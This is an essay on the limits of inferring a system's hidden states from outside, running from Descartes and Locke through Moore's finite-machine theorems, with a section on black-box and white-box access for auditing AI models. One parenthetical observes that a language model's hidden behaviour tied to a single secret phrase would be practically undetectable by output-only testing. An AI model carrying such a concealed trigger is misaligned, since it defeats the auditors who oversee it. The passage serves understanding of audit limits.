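# What a Partial Observer Can Know of Another System's Internal States

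## The question and three meanings of complete knowledge

Philosophy, control theory and computer science all study the problem of partial observation, in which one part of a larger system receives effects from another part and tries to infer that part's internal states from them. People do this with engines, animals and one another. The question is whether enough patience and cleverness would give an observer complete knowledge of those states, or whether something would always remain unknown. The answer depends largely on what "complete knowledge" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

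In this report, an observer is a finite part of a system that registers effects of other parts. It need not reason about them, so a thermostat that registers the warmth of a room is an observer. The interface is the set of effects through which one part can influence or test another. Between a driver and an engine, it includes the pedals, the noise, the dashboard needles and many things the driver never thinks of using. A system's internal state is whatever inside it, together with its next input, determines what it does next.

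That last definition comes from the theory of machines, and the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave a simple example of it. A wheel turns through a third of a circle once a second, moving from position q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1, unless someone outside stops it by switching a lever on. A lamp lights only when the wheel is at q3. Given the wheel's present position and the future movements of the lever, these rules determine everything the machine will do. If the lever and the lamp are the whole interface, the machine is a black box, which is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose interior the observer cannot.

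### State, mechanism and explanation

Suppose a visitor has the full table of rules for Turing's wheel and finds the lamp dark. She has knowledge of the mechanism, which means knowing all of a system's possible states and the rules that lead from one to the next. She does not have knowledge of the state, which means knowing which internal state the system is in at a given time, because the lamp is dark at both q1 and q2. She also can't learn from the table what the wheel is for, since the table would be the same whether the wheel was timing a warning light or counting something off in threes.

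She could learn the state by waiting one more second with the lever off. But Edward Moore proved that for some machines, no experiment can determine the state in which the machine began. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens his theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

Suppose a repairman who has never seen the table lifts the lid for an instant and sees the wheel at q2. He knows only the current state, so he cannot say where the wheel will go next, what the lever does, or why anyone built the machine.

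Something close to this happened with Enigma, the German cipher machine. By 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau had obtained, through a French spy, some of the keys (starting settings) that German operators used, but it did not have the wiring of the rotors that scrambled the letters. Late that year the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring with the help of those keys. The Bureau then knew the mechanism but needed ways to find the settings in use. One aid was a card catalogue that Rejewski designed, which was complete by about 1936. The Bureau always knew what the machine was for, so the case separates only knowledge of the state from knowledge of the mechanism.

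Knowledge of the explanation means knowing what a mechanism computes or represents, in terms a person can use. A child with a pocket calculator has this knowledge when she knows that the machine adds and multiplies and that the lit figures stand for numbers. She could not draw any of its circuits, and she doesn't know what number the last user left in its memory. This is the loosest of the three notions, because what counts as a usable term depends on who has to use it.

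### A box with one button and one lamp

The differences are easier to handle with an even simpler device, a closed box with one button and one lamp. The lamp is off at the start, and any one of three machines might be inside.

Machine A turns the lamp on at the first press, off at the second, on at the third, and so on forever. It needs two internal states, which are the two positions of an electrical switch that flips at every press. Knowing its state means knowing which position the switch is in. Knowing its mechanism means knowing that there are two states and that each press moves the machine from one to the other. The explanation is that the lamp shows whether the number of presses so far is odd or even.

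Machine B does the same for 1,000 presses and then leaves the lamp off for good. Press 1,000 turns the lamp off in both machines, so B first differs from A at press 1,001, when A lights its lamp and B does not. B has to count the presses, which takes 1,001 internal states, one for each number of presses from 0 to 999 and one for "finished". Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-two logarithm of its number of states, which gives A a capacity of 1 and B just under 10 (the computer at Manchester in 1950 had about 165,000). Although B is much more complicated inside, nobody at the button could tell it from A during the first 1,000 presses.

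B also shows that knowing the mechanism may reveal little about the state. If a newcomer knows that the box holds B and finds the lamp dark, the machine could be in any of 501 states: the 500 even counts below 1,000, and "finished". She can find out which it was by counting presses until the lamp fails to light when it should, but this runs the machine to its end, so it is no longer in the state she wanted to know about.

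Machine C has different parts from A, but the two are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Instead of A's switch, C has a steel ball and two cups. Each press tips the ball from one cup into the other, and when the ball is in the right-hand cup, its weight closes the lamp's circuit.

Nobody has yet tested the difference between A and B, but anyone who starts with a fresh box and presses the button 1,001 times will find it. No test from outside can reveal the difference between A and C, if "outside" means using only the button and the lamp. Someone who picks up the box and hears the ball roll has learned something about C, but only by widening the interface. A real object and an investigator can affect each other in far more ways than the investigator has chosen to use, so a claim that something cannot be learned from outside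 must state the interface.

A and C have the same scheme of states and rules, but their states are made of different things. A person at the button can know the mechanism if it is only the scheme, but not if it includes what the states are made of, because he cannot tell whether A or C is in front of him. Philosophers disagree over whether this difference is important.

### Certainty and prediction

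How much a person knows is a separate question from whether that person could be wrong. Someone who has pressed the button 1,000 times may be quite certain that the box holds A even if it holds B. If the builder has told his neighbour that the box holds A, she may know its mechanism in the ordinary sense of "know", although she cannot rule out that the builder mixed up two boxes. How much confidence 1,000 uneventful presses should give is a question for probability theory, and the answer depends partly on how common machines like B were to begin with.

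Complete knowledge of a system's internal state also does not always make its next output certain. Turing discussed computers with a random element, whose instructions include steps such as throwing a die and storing the result. In such a machine, the internal state and the input determine only the probability of each outcome. A person who knew the entire table and the exact present state could still be unable to predict the next output, and further inspection would not help because the result of the throw does not exist yet. Turing added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, since a machine that worked through the digits of pi could produce a similar effect.

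Knowledge of a state can also be approximate, and how much this matters depends on the system. Turing wrote that in the universe at large, shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Machines that jump from one definite state to another lack this sensitivity, so reasonably accurate knowledge of their state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it many steps later. He granted that strictly no such machines exist, since everything really moves continuously, but treating a light switch or a computer as one works very well.

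Two further cases in the same paper suggest that a small programme can be hard to predict from its replies, and that someone can partly predict a system while knowing little about what is inside it. The first is a programme that Turing had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He offered no proof that this was impossible, but trying every number is impractical because there are about 10<sup>16</sup> of them, which at two seconds each would take roughly 600 million years. The second case is a machine that learns from a teacher. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able, to some extent, to predict what the pupil would do.

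### Neural networks and the two kinds of access

Machines that learn in this way are now common, and most of them are neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a typical layer, the program multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through a long series of small adjustments that gradually improve the network's answers to examples. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same while the activations change with every input.

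A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A surrounding program picks one, usually at random with more probable options favored, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The outputs are the reply that a user reads and, in some cases, the probabilities behind it.

This makes a language model an unusual case for the three kinds of knowledge. Anyone who has the weights and the program has the whole mechanism, stored as arithmetic. Anyone who also has the text so far can compute every activation, and so know the model's state more exactly than anyone has ever known the state of an animal's brain. But having the mechanism and the state is not enough to explain the model, because nobody can tell just by looking at billions of numbers what they represent or why the model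 gave one answer and not another.

Most people who deal with such a model have far less information than this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an outside inspector might have into levels. An inspector with black-box access can design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. White-box access adds full access to the weights, the activations and the gradients (which show how a small change in a weight or an input would alter the result), and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include some activations, or the probabilities from which the model picks its words. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documents and training data.

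Other papers define these levels of access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, grey-box access includes logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but no weights. White-box access in that paper includes the training data, which an auditor with white-box access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) typically does not get. Two plainer terms avoid this confusion. Output-only access means being able to query a model and read its answers, but not its weights or activations. Internal access means being able to read, and usually alter, the weights and activations.

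*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. That ability is a fair measure of how much of the mechanism the auditor has, but a poor measure of explanation, because a perfect copy of a model is as hard to understand as the original. Opening the button box would immediately show whether it held a switch or a ball, but a person who inspects the inside of a language model finds a great many numbers that are hard to interpret.

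There are three positions in the debate about how much an observer can know. The first is that an observer which is a finite part of a larger system knows the other parts only from the outside, and can infer what is inside them with some probability but never completely. The second is that an observer can often work out a hidden internal state from inputs and outputs, given enough of them and a good account of how the system works. The third is that nothing is hidden, because an observer who knew the whole pattern of a system's behaviour would know everything there is to know about its states.

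## The argument that a part knows other parts only from outside

Philosophers have often illustrated the first position with a clock. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes explained magnetism, fire and much else by the motions of particles too small to see. He then conceded that quite different causes might have produced the same things. A craftsman, he argued, can make two clocks that look alike and keep time equally well although their wheels have nothing in common. God could likewise have produced the visible world in any number of ways, and no one could find out which he chose.

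This did not trouble Descartes much. He thought he had done enough if the causes he proposed would have effects matching everything people observe, because medicine, mechanics and the other practical arts deal only with what people can perceive. The French edition of 1647 adds that a false account of the causes would serve these arts as well as a true one, so long as the causes it described would have the same perceptible effects.

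About 45 years later the English philosopher John Locke asked how people sort things into kinds. They call a metal gold because it is yellow, heavy and easy to hammer, and because it melts in a furnace without boiling away. These qualities come from an arrangement of minute parts, which Locke called the real essence of gold and which nobody had seen. He compared two people's ideas of the famous clock at Strasbourg, one who knows all its springs and wheels and a countryman who only sees the hand move and hears the clock strike. He thought that even the most careful observer was further from knowing the real essence of a substance than the countryman was from knowing the clockwork. No one could explain, for example, why lead melts and stones do not.

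Locke's countryman knows what the clock is for, which is knowledge of the explanation, and when the hand points to three he knows something about its state. But he doesn't know the mechanism, and neither does a person looking at either of Descartes' clocks.

Einstein and Infeld took the argument further in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938). They compared someone trying to understand nature to a man with a watch he cannot open. He sees the hands move and hears the ticking, and if he is ingenious he forms a picture of a mechanism that would account for everything he observes. He can never be quite sure that no other picture would do as well. He cannot compare his picture with the actual mechanism, or even conceive of what such a comparison would be. He may still believe that as he learns more, his picture will grow simpler, explain more, and approach an ideal limit, which he may call objective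 truth.

The comparison is easy to imagine for a real watch, because a watchmaker makes it whenever he takes off the back. The remark makes sense only for nature as a whole, because any instrument a physicist used to look behind his observations would only give him more observations. It does not apply to an observer studying one part of nature, who can often examine that part in another way.

Einstein and Infeld also had doubts because experiments test a whole system of assumptions, never one assumption alone. They wrote that mechanics worked splendidly for the planets, but that another system with different assumptions might work just as well. Einstein had already supplied such a system. His theory of gravity describes a very different mechanism from Newton's but gives nearly the same planetary orbits. Astronomers could tell the two theories apart only by precise measurement. Mercury's orbit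 turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference.

### Why the observer is on the outside

The clock stories assume that the observer is outside. Descartes gave a reason for this assumption in his account of the senses. Objects move the ends of the nerves, the nerves pass the motion on to the brain, and only motion reaches it. A blow to the eye makes a person see sparks where there is no light, and a finger pushed into the ear makes them hear a hum. A sensation need not resemble its cause, since the pain of a sword cut is nothing like the movement of a blade.

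He also told of a girl with gangrene in her hand, whose eyes were covered whenever the surgeon came. The surgeon amputated her arm at the elbow and put linen bandages in its place, so for some days she did not know it was gone and complained of pains in one finger and then another. The nerves that used to reach her hand now ended near the elbow, where something was moving them just as the hand had. Because this had the same effect on her brain, she was mistaken about the state of her own arm.

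The senses also have limited resolution. Descartes pointed out that nerves are fairly thick, so very small bodies cannot move them. A tree grows every day, yet nobody has ever seen the particles it gains.

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza used similar ideas to make a general claim about finite minds. In his main work, published after his death in 1677, he argued that the mind perceives outside bodies only through changes in its own body. Each change depends on the nature of both bodies, just as the warmth a hand feels in bathwater depends on the temperature of both the hand and the water. The outside body also has a nature and causes apart from its effects on the perceiver's body, and the change does not contain them. Spinoza concluded that perception gives only inadequate knowledge of outside bodies, like having the conclusion of an argument without its premises.

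Spinoza applied the same reasoning to the observer's own body and mind. Through these changes, the mind gets no adequate knowledge of the parts of its body, of the body as a whole, or even of itself. His argument therefore does not depend on the thing observed being enclosed in a case.

For Spinoza, inadequate knowledge need not be false. Someone who looks at the sun imagines it to be about 200 feet away, and still does after learning that it is more than 600 Earth diameters away (the true figure is nearly 12,000). The image is a real effect of the sun on the body, and the error lies in taking it for complete knowledge of the sun. Although Spinoza had a low opinion of perception, he thought that reason gives adequate knowledge of what all bodies have in common.

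In *Letter 32*, written to Henry Oldenburg of the Royal Society in November 1665, Spinoza imagined a tiny worm living in the blood. The worm can tell the blood's particles apart by sight and work out by reason how they rebound or pass on their motion when they collide. It would take each particle for a whole rather than a part, and it could not know how the nature of the blood as a whole regulates the particles and makes them fit together. The blood also undergoes changes from outside causes. Spinoza thought that people live in their part of the universe as the worm lives in the blood.

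Nothing prevents the worm from knowing the insides of the particles around it. It understands its neighbours fairly well but doesn't see the larger system they belong to. This can spoil its predictions, because even a worm that knew every rule of collision would be surprised when something outside the blood made the particles move in a new way. But an observer who saw every nearby thing perfectly would be surprised too, so the worm example adds little to the case that interiors are hard to know.

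### Probability as the guide of limited beings

An observer who receives only effects has to infer their causes, and some inferences are more secure than others. In his 1736 defence of Christianity, the English clergyman Joseph Butler treated this as the normal condition of limited beings. Probable evidence, unlike a proof, comes in degrees. A man who has seen the tide ebb and flow once has only the slightest reason to expect it tomorrow, but people have watched the tides for so long that nobody now doubts they will continue. Nothing would be merely probable to an infinite intellect, because it would see with certainty whether each thing was true or false. For human beings, Butler wrote, probability is the guide of life, and a sensible person often has to act on it even when it is low.

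On this view, the word "probably" describes the observer's limited access to the watch. The wheels inside are not vague, and a being that could see them better would not need the word.

Butler borrowed from Locke a story about a prince in a hot country who had only ever seen liquid water and concluded that water never becomes hard. The prince's reasoning was natural, but he had seen water in too narrow a range of temperatures. He was in much the same position as someone who has pressed the button of machine B 1,000 times and takes it for machine A.

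Butler complained that Descartes had built a world on hypothesis. Descartes, however, thought his hypothesis was morally certain, meaning sure enough for the conduct of life, although God could make it false. People who have never been to Rome are morally certain that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so might have been lying. Descartes also gave the example of a reader who guesses that each character in a coded letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and finds that the text turns into good Latin. The writer may have used another code and meant something else, but if the letter is long, this is too unlikely to believe.

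Descartes thought he had decoded magnetism, fire and the structure of the world in the same way, using a few principles. He claimed more than moral certainty for the general outlines of his account, because he believed they followed from the simplest truths people know. He also believed that a good God would not have given people a faculty for telling truth from falsehood that misleads them when they use it properly.

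Physicists have since abandoned most of this account, including the screw-shaped particles with which Descartes explained magnets. His example of the letter suggests what went wrong. A reader who assumes that the writer shifted the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places has only a couple of dozen keys to try. Nearly all of them turn a long letter into gibberish, so a key that produces good Latin is almost certainly right. Descartes had far more freedom. He could give his particles whatever shapes and motions would produce the effects he already knew about, so a good fit was weak evidence. Similarly, if the writer of the letter could have chosen a new shift at random for every character, the coded text would have been compatible with any message of the same length.

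### The argument in four steps

These writers had different purposes, and none of them set out the argument they share in full. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An observer learns about another part of its system only through an interface.
2. The interface carries only effects of that part.
3. The same effects can have different causes.
4. So the observer knows the interior of the other part only by probable inference, and never with certainty.

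It is hard to deny that an observer learns particular facts about a thing through an interface. Nobody knows what is inside a particular watch without some contact with it, direct or indirect. Even the watchmaker learned about the wheels by seeing and handling them before he closed the case. A friend who hears him describe them relies on a longer chain of effects. Mathematics and other general reasoning may not need such contact. They can narrow down what a mechanism could be like, but they do not reveal which of the remaining possibilities is in the case.

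Effects can give knowledge of a system's interior, even though they are all that an interface carries. When the watchmaker takes off the back, he sees the wheels by the light they reflect, which is itself an effect. If effects could never give knowledge of their causes, he would not know the wheels even with the watch open, and Locke's countryman would not know the position of the hand. Anyone who grants that the countryman sees the hand has granted that effects sometimes reveal their causes. The wheels differ from the hand only in that the case blocks their light.

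Some interfaces reveal a system's entire state. Suppose Turing's wheel had a separate lamp for each of its three positions. A person who knew how the lamps were wired would still receive only light, but she would know the machine's state at every moment. With the original single lamp, she would have to wait and work out the state from a series of outputs. Engineers have developed general methods for recovering hidden states this way.

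An observer's interface can also change. Stones do melt, at higher temperatures than lead, and chemists now explain the difference by how strongly each material's atoms hold together. Since 1913 physicists have worked out how the atoms in many crystals are arranged from the way the crystals scatter X-rays. Locke doubted that people could discover how a substance's minute parts are arranged, and he was right that the senses people had could not reveal this. The physicists still relied on effects, but they found one that varied with the arrangement.

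### Whether different causes always stay hidden

Different causes can produce the same effect in many cases, but the conclusion holds everywhere only if this is true of everything an interface could carry. Descartes' two clocks look alike and keep the same time, but a clock has many other effects. Suppose one has a pendulum, the other has a balance wheel and a spring, and they agree in Paris. In 1672 the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day, because gravity is slightly weaker near the equator. A clock with a balance wheel would not have slowed for that reason, so taking both clocks to Cayenne would have revealed the difference without anyone opening them.

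Locke had noticed something similar in chemistry. Chemists sometimes found that one sample of sulphur or antimony lacked qualities they had found in another. He took this as evidence that people sort things by their outward qualities and not by their inner constitution. It is equally good evidence that harder tests can reveal a difference in constitution.

A defender of the argument can answer that the observer will always miss some difference. A craftsman could add an idle wheel, or build machine C to match machine A. This is correct if the observer is limited to a fixed list of effects, such as those of one button and one lamp. But an idle wheel that never affects what the clock does is not part of its internal state, and an observer who cannot tell A from C misses only what the states are made of. Machine B is a more serious worry, because its rules differ from A's and the observer may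 stop testing too early to find out. The clock stories do not address how far testing can remove that worry, which is a mathematical question.

A more recent argument that incomplete knowledge is unavoidable comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Heylighen (1993) argued in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge* that any control system's model of the world must be incomplete. He gave reasons for this but no proof. Signals travel no faster than light, so information is always slightly out of date when it arrives. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits what a system can learn by measurement. No system can represent itself completely, so none can fully know how its own actions will come back to affect it. A model must also be simpler than the thing it models, or running it would take as long as waiting for the event.

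The reasons on this list limit different things. The delay of light limits knowledge of another system's present state, but not knowledge of a mechanism that stays the same. The point about simplicity is a good one for models of an observer's whole environment, but it fails for some parts of that environment. Someone who knows that the box holds machine A has a complete model of its two states, and can immediately tell whether the lamp will be on after press 1,000,001 because the number is odd. Heylighen gives good grounds for thinking that no controller knows everything, but this doesn't settle how well a controller can know any one thing.

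### Certainty, completeness and knowledge

If every interface leaves some room for error, observers can never be certain about interiors. It does not follow that they lack knowledge of them, since people who have never visited Rome can still know where it is. If knowledge required certainty, nobody would know that the sun will rise tomorrow, and the inside of a watch would be no less knowable than most other things.

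A person's knowledge can be uncertain and still be complete. A watchmaker who examines a closed watch of a familiar model may be right about every wheel, though he could in principle be wrong about all of them. The clock arguments give reason to think he could be mistaken, but no reason to think his account of the watch is incomplete.

The argument also does not determine how probable an inference is. Descartes observed that people who know machinery can often easily infer a machine's hidden parts from its visible parts and its purpose. He offered this as a model for reasoning about invisible particles. But a mechanic has years of experience of what craftsmen build, and can use it to rule out most of the possible arrangements. Nobody had comparable experience of how God builds particles. The same kind of inference from effects to hidden causes can therefore be nearly certain for a watch but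 little better than a guess for a magnet.

### Natures that no behaviour would reveal

Some philosophers defend a stronger claim, to which none of these objections applies. They hold that an observer who knew how a thing would behave in every circumstance, and how all its parts were arranged, would still not know what the thing is like in itself.

Rae Langton found such a claim in the work of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who held that people cannot know "things in themselves". In a 1998 book, she argued that Kant meant substances with intrinsic properties, properties a thing could have even if it were alone in the universe. People learn about things only by being affected by them, so they learn about the power of those things to affect others. On Langton's reading of Kant, a thing's intrinsic properties do not settle what powers it has, since God could have given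 it the same properties with different powers. Knowing its powers therefore does not reveal its intrinsic properties. She called this view Kantian humility.

The American philosopher David Lewis reached a similar result from different premises in a paper that circulated for several years before it was published in 2009, after his death. If physicists had a final theory that mentioned mass and charge, someone could use a method devised by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey to remove those names and say only that there are some properties that relate to one another, and to what people observe, in the ways the theory describes. Every observation that supports the original theory would support the rewritten one equally well. If the properties that play the roles of mass and charge were swapped, everything would look the same. Lewis concluded that nobody can know which property plays which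 role, but he did not find this alarming. He called the view Ramseyan humility.

Opening the case would not help. Someone who finds the steel ball in machine C recognises steel by its weight, its hardness and the way it reflects light, which are all effects it has on scales, fingers and eyes. A chemist who examined its atoms would still only learn more about what they do.

Lewis's argument assumes that two properties could swap all their causal roles without changing their identities. Some philosophers reject this assumption because they think that being mass consists in doing what mass does. Jonathan Schaffer accepted the assumption but rejected Lewis's conclusion. In a 2005 reply, he argued that a world where the properties had swapped roles is just another sceptical possibility, like the possibility that a person's whole life is a dream. Both fit all the evidence. Most philosophers think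 that people know they have hands despite the possibility that they are dreaming, and Schaffer argued that the usual explanations of this knowledge work equally well for knowledge of basic properties.

His reply is convincing if Lewis objects only that the evidence leaves a rival possibility open, since evidence almost always does. But a person who knows that she has hands can say a good deal about what hands are, whereas someone who claims to know which property plays the role of mass can identify it only as the one that plays that role. Whether this counts as knowing the property depends partly on how demanding the word "know" should be. Either way, swapping one property for another in that role would not change what any system does next. Someone who knew all of a machine's states by their roles in its rules, and knew which of them it was in, would still know all of this if Lewis were right.

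## What finite testing of a closed box can show

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* examined how much a person could learn about a closed machine by testing it for long enough. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the same question a chapter in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published that year.

Moore's machines have finitely many states, inputs and outputs, and work in steps. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes the rules of such a machine with two functions. F(s) is the output in state s, and Δ(s, σ) is the state that follows s when the input is σ. A machine's full table lists the values of both functions for every state and input. For machine A, whose switch has positions 0 and 1, the table has four entries: F(0) = off, F(1) = on, Δ(0, press) = 1 and Δ(1, press) = 0.

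In an experiment, the experimenter feeds a finite sequence of inputs into the machine and records the outputs. She may choose each input based on the outputs so far. Moore called an experiment simple if she has only one copy of the machine, and multiple if she has several copies that all start in the same state.

Ashby began with an engineer who has a faulty, sealed bomb-sight and must decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or throw it away. The engineer can only work the controls, watch what happens and keep a record. Ashby called the theory of the black box "merely the theory of real objects or systems", with close attention to what information passes from the object to the observer. He hoped the theory would help doctors treat patients. A patient is a harder case than a bomb-sight because an organism's inputs include every variable whose change directly affects it, and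 nobody has a full list of those.

He also explained why an observer's records of the past are useful. A visitor sees his friend's dog run into a corner and cringe as a car goes by, and doesn't understand why until the friend tells him that a car hit the dog six months ago. The visitor needs to know about the accident only because he cannot see the present state of the dog's brain. Similarly, someone who has counted every press since machine B was new knows its internal state without opening the box.

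### A lower limit on the number of states, but no upper limit

Suppose someone tests a new box without knowing what is in it. After one press she has seen the lamp both off and on, so the box has at least two states. If the lamp alternates for 1,000 presses and then stays dark at press 1,001, the box must have at least 1,001 states.

The reasoning relies on Ashby's point that a machine with N states, kept in constant conditions, must begin to repeat itself within N steps. There are 1,001 moments from just before the first press to just after the thousandth, so a machine with at most 1,000 states would have been in the same state at two of them. The lamp alternated throughout, so those two moments would be an even number of presses apart. With only one button, a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats the same loop forever, so the lamp would have kept alternating and lit at press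 1,001. It did not light, so the machine has more than 1,000 states.

Tests cannot set an upper limit in this way. For any machine S and any finite set of tests, the longest of which has L inputs, a builder can make a second machine that contains a copy of S and a counter. It gives the same outputs as S for the first L inputs and a different output for the next one. The second machine passes every test in the set, although one more input would expose it. The builder can do this for any L, so no finite record shows that a box holds S. Machine B is an economical version of this second machine, where S is machine A and L is 1,000.

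This is Moore's second theorem, which Fields (2012) quotes in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*. Given any machine and any multiple experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same outcome, and these are "experimentally distinguishable" from the first. Because the theorem covers multiple experiments, testing many identical boxes would not help, since every box could contain the same counter. And because the other machines are distinguishable, the theorem concerns differences that a longer test would find, rather than behaviourally equivalent pairs like A and C. But the tester doesn't know how long that test would need to be.

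Machines with counters are common. Chris Fields, who applies Moore's work to physics, gives alarm clocks, time bombs and ordinary computer programs as examples.

The theorem still allows a tester to guess correctly. If she can restart the machine, she can try all input sequences in order of length and always guess the smallest machine that fits the results so far. Only finitely many machines are as small as the true one or smaller, and each one that behaves differently will eventually fail a test. Once all of those have failed, her guess will predict every output correctly, but she cannot tell from the results that she has reached this point.

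Even this modest success is not always possible for machines with unlimited memory. Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* cites E. Mark Gold's theorem that every mechanical method of inferring rules from data fails to find some computable rule.

### A starting state that no single experiment reveals

A tester who has a machine's full table may still be unable to find out which state the machine was in when testing began. Svozil describes the problem as a game. One player hands over the complete table, secretly sets the machine to some state, and gives the other player the closed box. The second player may press whatever she likes, and wins if she can name the starting state.

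Machine D, which follows the example in Moore's paper, has four states, two buttons and a lamp.

| State | Lamp | Red button leads to | Blue button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | dark | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | lit | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine is in state 1. The player sees that the lamp is dark, so she knows the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If she presses red, the lamp lights. This rules out state 2, from which red would have left the lamp dark. But red leads to state 4 from both 1 and 3, so no further presses can show which of them the machine started in. If she presses blue instead, the lamp stays dark, which rules out state 3. But blue leads to state 3 from both 1 and 2, so she can no longer tell which of those it started in. Whichever button she presses first, she can't determine the starting state.

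Every pair of states in the table can be told apart. Red separates 1 from 2, blue separates 1 from 3, and either button separates 2 from 3. But to identify state 1 she needs the results of both buttons, and pressing one destroys the information she needs from the other. *Finite automata models of quantized systems* describes the general pattern, in which different inputs reveal different properties of the starting state and also drive the machine into a state that no longer depends on it.

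Moore proved only that some machines are like this. Calude and colleagues summarise the result too broadly as the impossibility of determining "the initial state of an automaton". Turing's wheel is an exception, since waiting for the lamp reveals where it started. Even with machine D, a player wins by pressing red if the machine started in state 2, or blue if it started in state 3.

The player also always learns machine D's present state. A lit lamp means state 4 after either red or blue, while a dark lamp means state 1 after red and state 3 after blue. She loses knowledge of the machine's past, but its present state is all she needs to predict what it will do from then on. Moore showed that if a machine has n states and tests can separate every pair of them, someone with the table can find its present state with at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs.

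The player can work out the starting state if she has a second box in the same state. She presses red on one and blue on the other, rules out both 2 and 3, and wins. *Computational universes* notes that Moore distinguished between having a single machine and having any number of identical copies. Restarting one machine works equally well, as long as the restart brings back the unknown state it was found in. A reset button that always returns machine D to state 4 wouldn't help. It's easy to save and exactly restore the state of a running computer program, but not that of an animal such as a dog.

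### When the number of states has a known limit

Moore's second theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about the machine's size. If she knows that it has at most n states, she has only finitely many tables to consider. With m inputs and p outputs, there are n<sup>nm</sup> × p<sup>n</sup> tables with n states. For a box with one button, one lamp and two states, that is 16 tables.

She also knows how long a test needs to be. If two machines with n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> states behave alike on every input sequence of up to n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> − 2 steps, they will always behave alike. To prove this, we can sort the states of both machines into groups by their present output, which for a lamp gives at most two groups. We then split any group whose members give different outputs after one input, then after two, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will,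 so every round before the splitting ends adds at least one group. There cannot be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>2</sub> − 2 rounds.

Machine A has 2 states and machine B has 1,001, so the formula gives 1,001 presses, which is exactly when they first differ. If a tester has been reliably told that her box has at most 1,001 states, and the lamp is still alternating at press 1,001, she can stop, because the box will behave like A forever.

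The tester has identified the behaviour and the smallest table that produces it. Calude and colleagues show how to find this table by merging all states that respond alike to every sequence of inputs, and they prove that the result is unique except for the names of the states. Suppose a box contains a wheel with four positions that advances at each press and lights the lamp at every second press. Positions 1 and 3 respond alike, and so do 2 and 4, so merging them gives machine A. The tester would never find out that the wheel had four positions. They also give two ten-state machines that behave identically, although no one can match up their states step for step in either direction. These two machines have different states and rules, whereas machines A and C differed only in what their states were made of, but testing cannot tell them apart either.

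A tester with only one copy faces a further difficulty if some inputs have permanent effects. If the red button blows a fuse, she cannot press it and then find out what the blue button would have done before the fuse blew. Moore therefore limited his result about identifying a single machine to machines that can get from any state to any other.

### The combination lock and Angluin's algorithm

A tester who knows the limit on size may still have far too much to do. Moore's example was a machine that works like a combination lock. It opens only after one particular sequence of inputs, and a wrong input sends it back to the start. If the secret sequence has 10 symbols and each is one of 50,000, the lock needs just 11 states: one for each number of correct symbols entered so far, from 0 to 9, and one for "open". But there are 50,000<sup>10</sup> possible sequences, or about 10<sup>47</sup>.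 At a billion sequences a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> years. (Some language models use a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments, so the figure also applies to a model with a hidden behaviour that only one ten-fragment phrase would set off.)

In general, a lock with n states and m symbols has m<sup>n − 1</sup> possible combinations, so the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of states. The search takes so long because a failed attempt rules out one combination and shows almost nothing else. If the same 11-state lock clicked after each correct symbol, a thief could find the first symbol in at most 50,000 tries, then the second, and so on, and would need no more than 500,000 tries in all. The states and the combination would be unchanged, but the thief could observe slightly more through the lock's interface.

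In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that avoids the exponential search, but it needs a teacher, which a closed box does not provide. Like any tester with a restart button, the algorithm can restart the machine, feed in a sequence and observe the output. It can also propose a complete machine to the teacher, who either confirms that the proposal is right or supplies a sequence on which it goes wrong.

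The learner assumes two input sequences lead to the same state until a follow-up test gives different results after them. When it has enough results to specify a machine, it proposes that machine. Each counterexample from the teacher makes it distinguish at least one more state, so if the smallest correct machine has n states, the learner makes fewer than n wrong proposals. The number of ordinary tests grows at most polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

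With machine B in the box, the learner would soon propose machine A, and the teacher would have to answer with a sequence of at least 1,001 presses. With the combination lock, the learner would propose a machine that never opens, and the teacher would have to reveal the combination. The teacher's answers replace the part of the search that takes 10<sup>30</sup> years.

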